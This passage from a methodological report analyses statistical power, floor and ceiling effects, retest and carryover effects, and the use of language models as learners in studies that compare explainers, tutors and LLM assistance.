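Prediction questions give many scored answers per learner, whereas a long practical task may give only one yes-or-no result. If nearly everyone fails the task, even a large trial has little power. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 novices, who worked on five practical tasks over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 novices to have access to both language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

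The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −9 to 6. This doesn't rule out a large benefit, because an extra 6 points would nearly double the 6.6 percent success rate without the models. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with the models divided by the rate without them, shows the uncertainty better. It is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

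Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. About 75 people per group would have given 90 percent power to detect that difference. They based these rates on separate estimates for each of the three tasks, and people have to succeed at all three, so errors in the estimates multiply. If the success rate on each task is 30 percent lower than estimated, the share who complete all three without models falls from 18.8 to about 6.4 percent.

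Given the floor effect, the trial had only about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. Hong and colleagues calculated these figures afterwards, but they used chosen effect sizes rather than the observed effect, which avoids the circularity that Card and colleagues warn about. The trial's one-sided test would have needed about 316 people per group to reach 80 percent power for a doubling.

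Suppose the circuit evaluator recorded only whether each learner passed, and 7 percent of the engineer's learners did. If the model's learners score 5 points lower on average, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, about 4 percent of the model's learners would pass. Detecting that difference takes about 910 learners per group instead of 205. Even with a pass mark that half of the engineer's learners reach, it would take about 320, because a pass/fail record doesn't distinguish someone who just fails from someone who gets everything wrong.

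#### What intermediate steps and pooling recovered

Separate results for each task were more informative than results for the whole sequence. On one task that many people completed, 68.8 percent succeeded with language models and 55.3 percent without them (P = 0.059). The interval for this 13.5-point difference runs from about −2 to 29 points. With one yes/no result per person, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more at the two-sided significance level used elsewhere in this report. The difference was significant among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement. However, attendance could depend on whether people found their resources helpful, so comparing everyone who entered the trial is safer.

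Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with language models was ahead on 21 of the steps. These results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. An ordinal regression handles this by using the furthest step each person reached, which also distinguishes someone who fails near the end from someone who never starts. It assumes that access to the models multiplies the odds of getting past any given step by the same factor. For the individual tasks, this analysis put the probability that the models helped at between 81 and 96 percent.

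The pooled analysis again used success or failure as the outcome, but combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model. The model included a skill level for each person, and a difficulty and a benefit from language models for each task. It assumed that the five benefits came from a common distribution, so the fewer successes a task has, the more its estimated benefit moves toward the average for all tasks.

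For the three-task sequence, the pooled risk ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval is about half as wide as the original on a ratio scale, an improvement that would normally require nearly four times as many people. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model's estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 percent.

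Part of this extra precision comes from assuming that the tasks resemble each other. That assumption may not hold, because participants got useful step-by-step instructions for one task but often got wrong answers on another. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had succeeded, although several alternative models gave similar pooled estimates. An evaluator who expects few people to succeed could specify both the steps and the pooled analysis in advance, which would make a positive result more convincing.

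The trial provides better evidence about assistance than about explanations. Participants with language models could consult them until the end, so their success doesn't show what they had learned. Both groups could also watch videos and read instructions online, and both named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### Interactive tools, tutors and videos

The comparison in *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is closer to one between explainers. Transformer Explainer is an interactive website that shows how a language model predicts the next word. Three groups of 30 people who knew little about the subject studied either the website, a blog post or a video, then took a seven-question quiz without their materials. Cho and colleagues used separate groups to avoid carryover. Their earlier usability study, with 145 participants, used a within-subject design and measured preference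 rather than learning. In that study, 74 percent preferred the website to a blog.

People who used the website answered 73.3 percent of the questions correctly, significantly more than those who used the blog or the video (one-sided P = 0.021 for each). With seven questions and the assumed differences among learners, a comparison between two groups has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the study could detect a difference of about 16 points. Judging from the P values, the observed differences were probably around 11 to 13 points. If the true difference were only 5 points, a study this size would rarely detect it, and the estimates that reached significance would average about 14 points. The result is good evidence that the website taught these questions better, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the advantage.

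The size of the website's advantage is also uncertain beyond this quiz, because the analysis allowed for differences between people but treated the seven questions as fixed. If that advantage varied between questions as much as the advantage of counterfactuals did in Sixt and colleagues' study, the standard error for a wider set of questions would be about 7.7 points, and a 13-point difference would not be statistically significant.

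The exclusions could also bias the comparison between sources. Cho and colleagues removed 38 of 128 participants, partly based on three questions about details of the source each person had studied. This check excludes people who didn't read or watch anything, but it may also exclude honest learners who remembered little. The questions differed between sources and could have been harder for one than another. If scores on the check correlated at 0.5 with quiz scores, and the check removed 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, two equally good sources would appear to differ by about 3 points.

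People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as those who used the website, but scored about as low on the quiz as those who read the blog. Some wrote that they had followed the video easily but could not remember the details during the quiz.

Crossover trials are less common in this research. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) used a crossover and found that an AI physics tutor outperformed a whole session of active learning in class. A student working alone with a tutor can also set their own pace and ask questions at any time, so the trial compared two ways of teaching and can't isolate the quality of the explanations.

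Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, also had each student learn in two ways. Students in two university computer science courses first taught a topic to an AI that played an ignorant student, then learned another topic from an AI tutor. Half of each course had the topics swapped. At the end, the students took a quiz with ten questions on each topic.

The average difference between 35 students' paired quiz scores under the two methods was exactly zero. The standard deviation of the differences was 1.72 questions, or 17.2 percentage points, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from about −6 to 6. Nominally, the study could detect a difference of about 8 points. However, the median score was 10 out of 10 with both methods, so at least half of the students could not have scored higher. The students had also already covered these topics in class, and without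 a pretest we can't tell how much the AI added.

Arun and colleagues always put the teaching session first. The tutored topic was therefore fresher in students' minds when they took the quiz, but they may also have been more tired when they studied it. Swapping the topics can't separate these effects from the difference between teaching and being tutored. The study's five parts took about two hours in total, and Arun and colleagues suspect that fatigue led some students to leave parts unfinished. They recommend separate groups for future studies. A harder quiz and a random session order would fix more of the problems than separate groups would, and could keep the crossover's advantage in power.

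### Realistic values for planning

The table puts the comparisons on a common scale, using two-sided tests at the 5 percent level and leaving out variation between test items.

| Study and comparison | People analysed | Observed difference, points | Detectable difference, points | Needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues, counterfactuals and grid | 62 and 71 | 3.7 | 10 | About 275 per group |
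| Hong and Roth, with and without explanations | 28 | 2.0 | 7 if judgments are independent | About 1,500 judgments per phase |
| Hong and colleagues, one task with and without language models | 77 and 76 | 13.5 | 22 | About 1,500 per group |
| Cho and colleagues, website and blog or video | 30 per group | About 11 to 13, inferred from P values | 16 | About 300 per group |
| Arun and colleagues, tutoring and teaching an AI | 35 | 0.0 | 8, ignoring the ceiling | About 95 in all |

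The differences between these sources of help range from 0 to about 13 points, and the largest have wide intervals. Only the highlighted concepts, which scored 49 points below the grid, differed enough for a small study to detect. These experiments compare very different ways of helping people, so two competent explainers of the same material might well differ by less. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a 5-point shortfall, even though none of the studies clearly had enough people to detect one. A study designed to detect a shortfall of 15 or 20 points will mostly pick up explanations that fail outright.

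The best direct evidence on variation between learners is the 17.2-point standard deviation of paired differences from Arun and colleagues. The figure assumed for the circuit crossover is almost the same, but for tests with twice as many questions. With ten-question tests, the circuit inputs would give about 22 points. The figure from Arun and colleagues is probably smaller because luck causes less variation when scores are nearly perfect. If the students averaged 90 percent, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points, and real differences between a student's two scores would have a standard deviation of about 11. This is close to the 10 points assumed for circuits, although it also includes differences that arose because some students knew one topic better than the other.

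All these samples were narrower than the general public. Sixt and colleagues recruited only people with academic degrees, most of Hong and Roth's volunteers used language models frequently, and Arun and colleagues' students were all studying computer science. An evaluator who recruits adults without such restrictions should probably plan for a learner standard deviation closer to 20 points than 15. The circuit study would then need up to 315 learners per group.

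A pretest can offset some of this, but self-ratings may not help much. In Cho and colleagues' study, people's ratings of their own mathematical ability and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict their quiz scores. In Hong and colleagues' study, nonverbal reasoning predicted success among people without language models on the task that many completed, with an odds ratio of 1.95 (interval 1.11 to 3.44). If that ratio is per standard deviation of reasoning, the correlation with success is about 0.3, and adjusting for reasoning would reduce the number of learners the circuit study needs by only 18 per group.

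Exclusions increase the number of people an evaluator must recruit. Sixt and colleagues dropped 20 percent of those who finished their main study, and Cho and colleagues dropped 30 percent of their initial participants. At those rates, the circuit evaluator would have to recruit between 513 and 586 people to end up with 410 learners. It is better to run attention and comprehension checks before assigning learners to explainers, because exclusions at that stage can't bias the comparison between explainers. If learners drop out later, the evaluator can follow Hong and colleagues, who kept everyone in the main analysis and counted dropouts as not having completed the tasks.

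## Measured practice and order effects

The crossover calculations used invented figures, assuming that practice adds 3 points to a learner's second score and that the engineer's method adds another 4. Psychologists have measured practice effects many times, because employers, universities and clinics often give people the same ability test more than once. Measurements of carryover are rarer, and the most useful come from survey experiments and a study in which people corrected a model's explanations.

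### How much people gain on a second test

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants. People who retook a cognitive ability test improved by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, after statistical adjustment. The gain was larger when the second test had the same questions and when people received coaching. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) cites four meta-analyses that put the gain from the first test to the second between 0.23 and 0.42 standard deviations. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found a gain of 0.28 standard deviations on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and process information at the same time.

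Much of this range depends on whether the questions change. Sommer and Arendasy's (2025) review of research on test construction, *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, gives average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for identical forms and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate forms. The conversions below use the 20-item circuit test's standard deviation of about 18 points.

| Kind of retest | Gain in standard deviations | Gain on the circuit test, points |
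|---|---|---|
| Alternate forms | 0.22 to 0.23 | About 4 |
| Ability tests overall | 0.26 | 4.7 |
| Working-memory tests | 0.28 | 5.1 |
| Identical forms | 0.37 to 0.42 | 6.7 to 7.6 |

An ordinary retest gain is about as large as the 5-point shortfall. If every learner studied with the engineer first and then took an alternate form of the test after the model's explanations, the shortfall would look like 1 point. If the second test reused the same questions, the model would seem to teach about 2 points better than the engineer. Counterbalancing the order removes both errors on average. Hong and Roth's before-and-after study had no counterbalancing, and its 2-point gain is smaller than the gain people usually get from repeating an ability test without any explanations.

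*Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* reports larger gains among people who chose to retake a test. They gained a third of a standard deviation on a knowledge test and half of one on a cognitive ability test, which would be 6 and 9 points on the circuit test. But people who retake a selection test usually did badly the first time, partly through bad luck, so their scores would probably rise somewhat even without practice.

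An alternate form helps only if its questions differ in more than surface features. Sommer and Arendasy report that when they don't, the gain is often almost as large as with identical questions. A program that changes the labels and layout of a circuit but keeps the same kind of fault would change only surface features, so the evaluator would still see a practice effect of about 7 points with a second set of 20 circuits made this way.

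### Why practice may not affect both orders equally

Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects in Cognitive Ability Testing*, describe three explanations for retest gains. People's ability may improve, they may learn strategies that work on that specific test, or they may become less anxious and more familiar with what the test requires. Their participants took a test of figural matrices, a kind of visual puzzle, seven times. The largest gain came at the second session, along with a substantial drop in how much anxiety distorted the scores.

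Lower anxiety should help learners about equally whoever taught them first, so counterbalancing cancels its effect. Learning better strategies may not help them equally. Sommer and Arendasy favour the explanation that people improve by noticing which strategies work, and can spare the attention for this only when the questions are fairly easy for them. This would explain why people with higher general ability gain more from retesting.

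Learners who start with the engineer average 70 percent on the first circuit test, compared with 65 percent for those who start with the model. The higher-scoring group may therefore learn more from taking the test. This would create a carryover gap even if the engineer's explanations taught no lasting method, and it would make the shortfall look smaller. The effect is probably slight when the groups differ by only 5 points, but it could matter more if one explainer's learners can answer most of the questions and the other's are mostly guessing.

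### Waiting and warming up

Retest gains shrink during a break between sessions, but slowly. Scharfen and colleagues cite estimates that the gains take between two and thirteen years to disappear. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, a study of patients after surgery, cites one finding that they diminish after about three months when people take tests frequently. Neither interval is practical for the circuit study, and a break of several months would also give learners time to forget what they were taught.

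The evaluator could instead let learners practise until their scores stop rising. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies with 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test. Working-memory scores kept rising until the fourth, as did the puzzle scores in Jendryczko and colleagues' experiment. In mental speed tests, response times kept falling over as many as four sessions without levelling off, so an evaluator who also times learners can't assume that practice has stopped helping when accuracy stops improving.

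For the circuit study, two practice tests of 20 minutes each would add about 63 hours of learners' time to the 158 hours the crossover already takes. Adults who know no electronics would also spend those tests guessing, which may reduce their anxiety but is unlikely to teach them much about finding faults. Counterbalancing removes the average practice effect without the extra time. Practice tests make more sense when the order can't vary, for example when everyone has to predict a model's answers first without explanations and then with them.

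### Learning during the test

Practice can also change scores within a single test. In Baker and colleagues' card-game data, the 504 players drew more often from the bad decks for about the first 20 choices, but preferred the good ones over the last 40.

Baker and colleagues added choices to the analysis in the order people made them and calculated the power to detect that the average share of good-deck choices differed from 50 percent, the rate expected from random choice. Over the first 40 choices, power was high because people chose good decks less than half of the time. By around 60 choices, later good choices had offset earlier bad ones, so the average was about 50 percent and power was near zero. Power then rose, reaching 80 percent by around 80 choices with the full sample. Over all 100 choices, people chose good decks 54 percent of the time. If the average was exactly 50 percent after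 60 choices, people must have chosen good decks about 60 percent of the time over the last 40.

More players would not have raised power at 60 choices, because the true average there was 50 percent. A researcher who stopped at 40 choices would have had plenty of power and would have concluded that people prefer the bad decks. The length of the test therefore determined both whether an effect appeared and its direction.

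The same problem can arise when two explainers' learners improve at different rates. For example, the engineer might teach a general method that is slow to apply at first, while the model gives quick tips that work immediately but don't lead to further improvement. If the engineer's learners are 10 points behind on the first circuit and move steadily to 10 points ahead on the last, they average about 5 points less than the model's learners on the first ten circuits and 5 points more on the last ten. These differences cancel over the full test, so testing more people would not reveal them.

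The evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether the study is about learners' first attempts or their performance once they are used to the task. In the second case, everyone can work through a few unscored circuits after reading the explanations. These should come without answers, because learners who can check their work may discover the method for themselves, which would shrink the difference between the explainers. Some risk of this remains even without answers. Sommer and Arendasy cite several studies in which people adapted their strategies during a test with little or no feedback.

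It also helps to record the order of the answers and compare the first and second halves of the test. Each learner should get the circuits in a different random order, or a drop in scores caused by harder circuits near the end could be mistaken for an effect of tiredness. A 10-item score is noisier than a 20-item score, so an evaluator whose main result is the second-half score would need 269 learners per group instead of 205.

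### Order effects when people correct a model

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested whether early experience with a model affects how people later respond to its explanations. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed which part had led a model to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no model, so the researchers could choose when the boxes were wrong. They measured accuracy as the share of the correct area that a participant's final box covered.

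In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images, and 60 percent of the model's boxes were correct. One group saw 40 percent correct boxes in the first half and 80 percent in the second, another saw the reverse, and a third saw 60 percent throughout. The groups' average accuracy was 76, 76 and 75 percent, respectively. The clearest order effect involved difficult images with wrong boxes. On those images, the boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the other two groups. The people who saw most of the errors early seem to have trusted the model a little less when they were unsure.

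The second experiment is closer to a crossover, because it measured how one session affects the next. Its 354 participants completed two sessions of 40 images and believed that the model had been updated in between. The boxes in the first session were correct 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time, depending on the group, but the second session was the same for everyone. All three groups averaged 78 percent accuracy in the second session. Given how much the participants varied, the 95 percent interval for the difference between two groups is about plus or minus 2 percentage points. That rules out a carryover effect of 4 points on overall accuracy.

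The result for agreement with the model is less certain. In the second session, agreement averaged 63 percent after the worst first session and 61 percent after the best. Pesenti and colleagues found no significant effect, but the interval for this 2-point difference runs from about −0.5 to 4.5. They did find a significant effect on accuracy that depended on whether the boxes were correct. With wrong boxes, accuracy was 68 percent after the worst first session and 69 or 70 percent after the others. They caution that this may be noise. The effect is also doubtful because their analysis allowed people to differ in overall accuracy but not in how easily wrong boxes misled them, which tends to produce too many false positives in comparisons of this kind.

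An earlier study by Nourani and colleagues found stronger order effects. People who first saw a system make correct decisions relied on it too much afterwards. Pesenti and colleagues point out that those participants chose which cases to look at and couldn't correct the system. They also suggest that people in their own second experiment may have reset their expectations when they heard about the update. If so, telling learners clearly that a new explainer is taking over might reduce the part of carryover that comes from trust, but not the part that comes from knowledge.

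### Direct comparisons of the two designs

Asking each person for a second answer can make an estimate more precise, as in the experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston published in 2021. In Liu and Zhang's reanalysis, first answers alone gave a difference of 0.289 points on the three-point scale, with a standard error of 0.070. Using both answers from each person gave 0.278, with a standard error of 0.033. The study would have needed about 4.6 times as many people to get the same precision from first answers alone.

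The estimate shrank by only 4 percent, but this is weak evidence that carryover was small. The first answers are so imprecise that the data are compatible with either no true shrinkage or true shrinkage of about 40 percent.

Precision improves most when a person's two answers are strongly correlated. Across 30 outcomes from published within-subject studies, Liu and Zhang found a median correlation of roughly 0.27, and only about a tenth of the outcomes had correlations above 0.54. The circuit example assumes 0.54, so it may be optimistic. With a correlation of 0.27, the crossover would need about 150 learners instead of 95. But a 20-item test measures a person more reliably than a single survey answer, so a higher correlation is plausible for test scores.

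Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2026) ran substantially larger experiments and, according to Liu and Zhang, found that designs with repeated measurements gave estimates about 20 percent smaller than designs in which each person answered once. If the circuit crossover shrank estimates by the same proportion, a 5-point shortfall would look like 4 points. The study would then need 149 learners for 80 percent power, still far fewer than the 410 needed for separate groups.

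The 20 percent is an average, and individual comparisons can be much further off. Liu and Zhang examined nine comparisons from Jordan and colleagues' experiments, with an average of about 2,900 people in each. The absolute size of the carryover gap averaged 0.70 times the pooled estimate. Since half of the gap ends up in the estimate, the typical bias was about 35 percent. Some gaps made effects look larger and others made them look smaller, and with samples this large, chance probably explains only a small part of them. An evaluator therefore can't correct a measured shortfall by dividing it by 0.8.

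### Why carryover could be larger in teaching

Participants in Pesenti and colleagues' study, like those in the survey experiments, had little to learn, because they could recognise a face before the study began. But when people learn about circuits from a series of explainers, the better the first explainer teaches, the less the learner resembles a beginner when the next explainer starts.

In the extreme case, learners retain everything, so after both sessions they perform as well as the better explanation allows. They then average 70, plus any practice effect, whichever explainer came first. The first tests show a shortfall of 5 points and the second tests show none, so the pooled estimate is 2.5 points, a loss of half the shortfall. The average loss in surveys is 20 percent. Restoring 80 percent power would take 380 learners, almost as many as separate groups need, and each would spend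 twice as long in the study.

Real learners forget some of what they learn, but too slowly for a short break to remove order effects. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, more than half of the advantage from studying with AI remained a week later.

Surveys may show more carryover than a circuit test would, because respondents may want to seem consistent. Someone who has just supported spending on the poor may, for that reason, give a similar answer about welfare. A circuit test has right answers, so learners have no reason to repeat a mistake for the sake of consistency. I expect this difference to matter less than retained knowledge, since teaching is meant to produce it.

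The direct way to find out is to run both designs side by side and compare their estimates, as the survey researchers did. This is hardly feasible for a single evaluator, because detecting that a crossover had turned a 5-point shortfall into 4 points would take more than 5,000 learners in each of the separate groups, even if the crossover itself were perfectly precise. A more realistic approach is to calculate the result under a range of carryover gaps, say from −2 points, which corresponds to the average shrinkage in surveys, to −5 points, for learners who keep everything.

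## Experiments in which models were the learners

Detecting a 5-point shortfall takes hundreds of people, and few experiments have had that many. Language models are much cheaper to use as learners. Roytburg and colleagues collected about 6.4 million answers from small models, far more than any experiment with people could collect. But millions of answers can come from very few learners, and a model may not use an explanation the way a person would.

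An evaluator can teach a student model, meaning a model used as a learner, in two ways. The first is to put the explanations in the model's prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, so it retains nothing after the conversation ends. The second is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the explanations so that its weights change. Yang and colleagues taught their five students by fine-tuning and then tested them on new problems.

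Fine-tuning is closer to the circuit study because the student takes the test without the explanations. A prompted student can't do this, because what it learned from the explanations exists only in its prompt. The nearest equivalent is to explain some examples and test the student on others. Poché and colleagues did this with 20 examples for learning and 20 for testing.

### What resetting a learner changes

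In the circuit crossover, learners who started with the engineer carried the engineer's method into the next session. A model has no such memory unless the evaluator supplies it. A new conversation or a fresh copy of the original weights resets the student, so it can study with every explainer in turn without carryover or practice effects. The definition of the true shortfall requires this reset, which is impossible with people. The evaluator also doesn't need to counterbalance the order of explainers and can use the same test for all of them.

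The evaluator should also reset the student between test questions. In the original ConSim format, one message contained all 20 test texts, so the student could see the other questions and its own earlier answers. Poché and colleagues switched to 20 separate requests and also changed the layout of the explanations. Scores rose significantly for eight of ten prompt types, and results under the two formats correlated at 0.87. Because several things changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the separate requests contributed.

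Resetting the student model can't remove what it learned before the study. If it was originally trained on the test problems, it may answer them from memory no matter who gives the explanation.

### A second run is not a second learner

A run is one round of teaching and testing a student model. Two runs of the same student can give different scores because generating text involves random choices, and fine-tuning adds others, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Averaging a student's scores over ten seeds reduces this randomness, but the average still reflects only that student's strengths and gaps.

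Let the shortfall vary from student model to student model, and let every student study with both explainers. Then

variance of the mean shortfall = (variance of the shortfall across models + 2 × variance between runs / runs per explainer) / number of student models

The crossover formula also applies here, with runs in place of test items. Suppose the shortfall has a standard deviation of 4 points across models and a single run has a standard deviation of 2. With eight models run once per explainer, the estimated mean shortfall has a variance of (16 + 8) / 8 = 3, or a standard error of 1.7 points. With two models run ten times per explainer, the variance is (16 + 0.8) / 2 = 8.4, or a standard error of 2.9 points, despite more than twice as many runs.

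| Student models | Runs per explainer | Runs in all | Standard error, points | Typical 95 percent margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 2.9 | ±37 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 2.1 | ±6.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 1.7 | ±4.1 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 1.1 | ±2.3 |

The last column accounts for having to estimate the variation from the students in the study, which is almost impossible to do reliably with only two. With one run per explainer, a t-test needs ten student models to have 80 percent power to detect a 5-point shortfall. With unlimited runs, it would still need eight.

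An evaluator who counts each run of a student model as a separate learner will often report shortfalls that don't exist. With two student models and ten runs each, an evaluator who considers only the variation between runs will estimate a standard error of 0.6 points instead of 2.9. Even if the explainers are equally good on average over all student models, this evaluator will find a significant difference about two-thirds of the time.

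Some experiments need only one student. For example, a company may want to know which explanations work best for the model it already uses to check another model's work. Variation across models then doesn't affect the comparison, and four runs per explainer are enough to detect a difference of 5 points.

A single run per explainer is too few. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one student on each of two teachers' solutions and gets scores of 80.6 and 81.0 percent. If a run has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 0.4-point difference has a standard error of 2.8, and its interval runs from about −5 to 6. Detecting a true difference of 0.4 points would take nearly 400 runs per teacher. With only one run each, the developer also can't estimate the standard deviation between runs.

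Poché and colleagues used 50 seeds in ten groups of five, which is unusually thorough, but their seeds select the texts in the prompt, so they sample items rather than learners. One seed gives 20 predictions, and at 70 percent accuracy chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Pooling five seeds lowers this to about 4.6, but all the scores still come from the same student model.

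### Weak models that continue a stronger model's reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues had 12 open reasoning models work on 7,033 problems, which gave 84,396 traces. The problems included 5,000 mathematics competition problems (the MATH dataset), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic questions from law school admission tests (LSAT). The main students were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Neither had special training in reasoning.

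The procedure cuts a correct trace after every third sentence. The student receives the problem and the part of the trace before the cut, writes up to 1,024 tokens of its own, and gives an answer. Because traces differ in length, the procedure measures each cut's position as a percentage of the full trace, in 50 bins of 2 percent.

First-order transfer utility is the student's accuracy averaged over those 50 steps. If a student always failed before the halfway point and always succeeded after it, the score would be 50 percent. The 12 models scored between 34 and 60 percent on MATH (with a standard deviation of about 9 points), between 47 and 67 on GPQA (about 7) and between 41 and 57 on LSAT (about 5). These standard deviations are somewhat larger than the 4 points assumed for engineers, but the engineers were supposed to be equally skilled and these models weren't.

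Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the useful information is spread. For each trace, it records the step at which the student first answers correctly. If h is the share of traces whose first correct answer comes at a given step, then

second-order transfer utility = −Σ h log h / log 50

where the sum runs over the 50 steps. The result is 0 when every first success comes at the same step and 100 percent when they are spread equally over all of them. If half came at the first step and half at the last, it would be about 18 percent. A model that withholds the decisive step until the end would score low, and so would one that gives away the answer at the start.

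The student, a weaker model, gets part of the solution to the problem it has to solve, so the experiment tests whether it can follow and finish the reasoning. The result doesn't measure learning, because a student could do so without being able to solve the next problem alone.

#### Length and leaked answers

Longer traces had higher first-order transfer utility, with correlations of 0.83 on MATH, 0.83 on GPQA and 0.69 on LSAT. Part of this may come from measuring progress in percentages, because the same percentage of a longer trace contains more tokens. On MATH, the first tenth of an average trace is about 450 tokens for OpenReasoning-32B and 58 for GPT-OSS-120B. The original and length-adjusted rankings correlated at 0.73 across all three datasets pooled, but at only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, and neither of those two correlations is significant with 12 models.

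Leaked answers can also affect a model's rank. About 16 percent of correct MATH traces stated the answer before the halfway point. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the part of each trace before any detected answer. Most models kept roughly the same rank on MATH and LSAT, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, first in the overall ranking, fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. On MATH, it went from leading OpenReasoning-32B by 2 points to trailing it by 15. The detector missed some leaks and wrongly flagged some sentences, so the new figures are approximate, but a few errors are unlikely to explain a change that large.

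#### What the correlation with accuracy is worth

The best-known number in the paper by Roytburg and colleagues is the correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its first-order transfer utility, with a narrow 95 percent interval of −0.42 to −0.36. They computed the interval by resampling the traces 1,000 times for each combination of dataset, reasoning model and student, with the same 12 reasoning models in every sample. The interval therefore covers uncertainty from the choice of traces but not from the choice of models. A claim about reasoning models in general must account for the uncertainty from sampling only 12 models.

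The correlation also depends on pooling the datasets, since it uses 36 points, one for each model on each dataset. The models were most accurate on MATH, averaging 83 percent, and had their lowest transfer utility there. On GPQA they averaged 50 percent and had their highest transfer utility. This difference between datasets produces a negative correlation even if accurate models explain as well as inaccurate ones. The published scores are enough to recalculate the correlation with that difference removed.

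| Calculation | Rank correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 36 points, new samples of traces (published) | −0.39 | −0.42 to −0.36 |
| MATH only, 12 models | −0.25 | −0.72 to 0.38 |
| GPQA only, 12 models | −0.13 | −0.66 to 0.48 |
| LSAT only, 12 models | −0.06 | −0.61 to 0.53 |
| Overall ranks of the 12 models | −0.17 | −0.68 to 0.45 |

The intervals for 12 models use a standard approximation and may be slightly too narrow, but they still include a strong negative correlation, no correlation, and a moderate positive one. Detecting a correlation of −0.39 with 80 percent power would take about 50 reasoning models, and detecting one of −0.17 would take about 270. Elsewhere, such as when comparing rankings between datasets, the paper uses intervals based on resampling the 12 models, and those are much wider.

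The choice of problems is also unclear. According to the main text, the measure covers only problems that all 12 models solved, but the appendix describes using every problem that the given model solved. The appendix's leakage analysis covers 49,991 correct MATH traces, even though the three datasets contain only 1,761 problems that all 12 models solved. If the appendix is right, less accurate models had an advantage. QwQ-32B solved just 40 percent of the MATH problems, presumably the easier ones, which a student would find easier to finish too. This alone could produce a negative correlation.

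The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last, but it is unknown whether accuracy generally makes reasoning less useful.

Transfer utility may still be worth measuring, because it predicted false alarms when Roytburg and colleagues had weak models check traces for errors. On MATH, with errors inserted into correct traces, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms for explainers with higher transfer utility. Across 11 explainers, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 (interval roughly 0.65 to 0.97) with precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong. On GPQA, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length. Phi-3-Mini could barely distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones there, so its judgments had little to do with the quality of the explanations.

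### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual simulation. For example, the tested model decides whether a patient has heart disease, and the student predicts its decision about a second patient who differs in one or two features. The student makes this prediction once without the explanation of the first decision and once with it. The second patients are real entries from the same dataset, which avoids the odd or impossible cases that a program can create by altering the first patient's features. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas.

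Written as a formula, their adjustment for the room left to improve is

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the tested model Qwen 3 32B, students were right 71.2 percent of the time without explanations and 81.4 percent with them. The gain of 10.3 points was 35.6 percent of the possible 28.8. Across the 18 tested models, this share ranged from 11.0 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

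Even a perfect explanation may not reach 100 percent, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated how well a student could do if it always knew the most likely answer. The limit was 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Their explanations therefore achieved 46 and 38 percent of what was attainable, which separates the two models more clearly than their nearly equal raw scores do. An evaluator comparing explainers of similar quality should also run the tested models more than once.

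Despite the average gain, about 6 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the tested model, led all five student models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve in a moral dilemma and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the pedestrians' sexes were swapped. The gain also varied so much by dataset that an evaluator's conclusion from a single dataset could have depended on which one they chose. It averaged 42.8 percent on the diabetes data but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30.4 percent.

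#### Five students, and two of them different

The five student models did not benefit equally.

| Student model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain, points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 11.9 | 34% |
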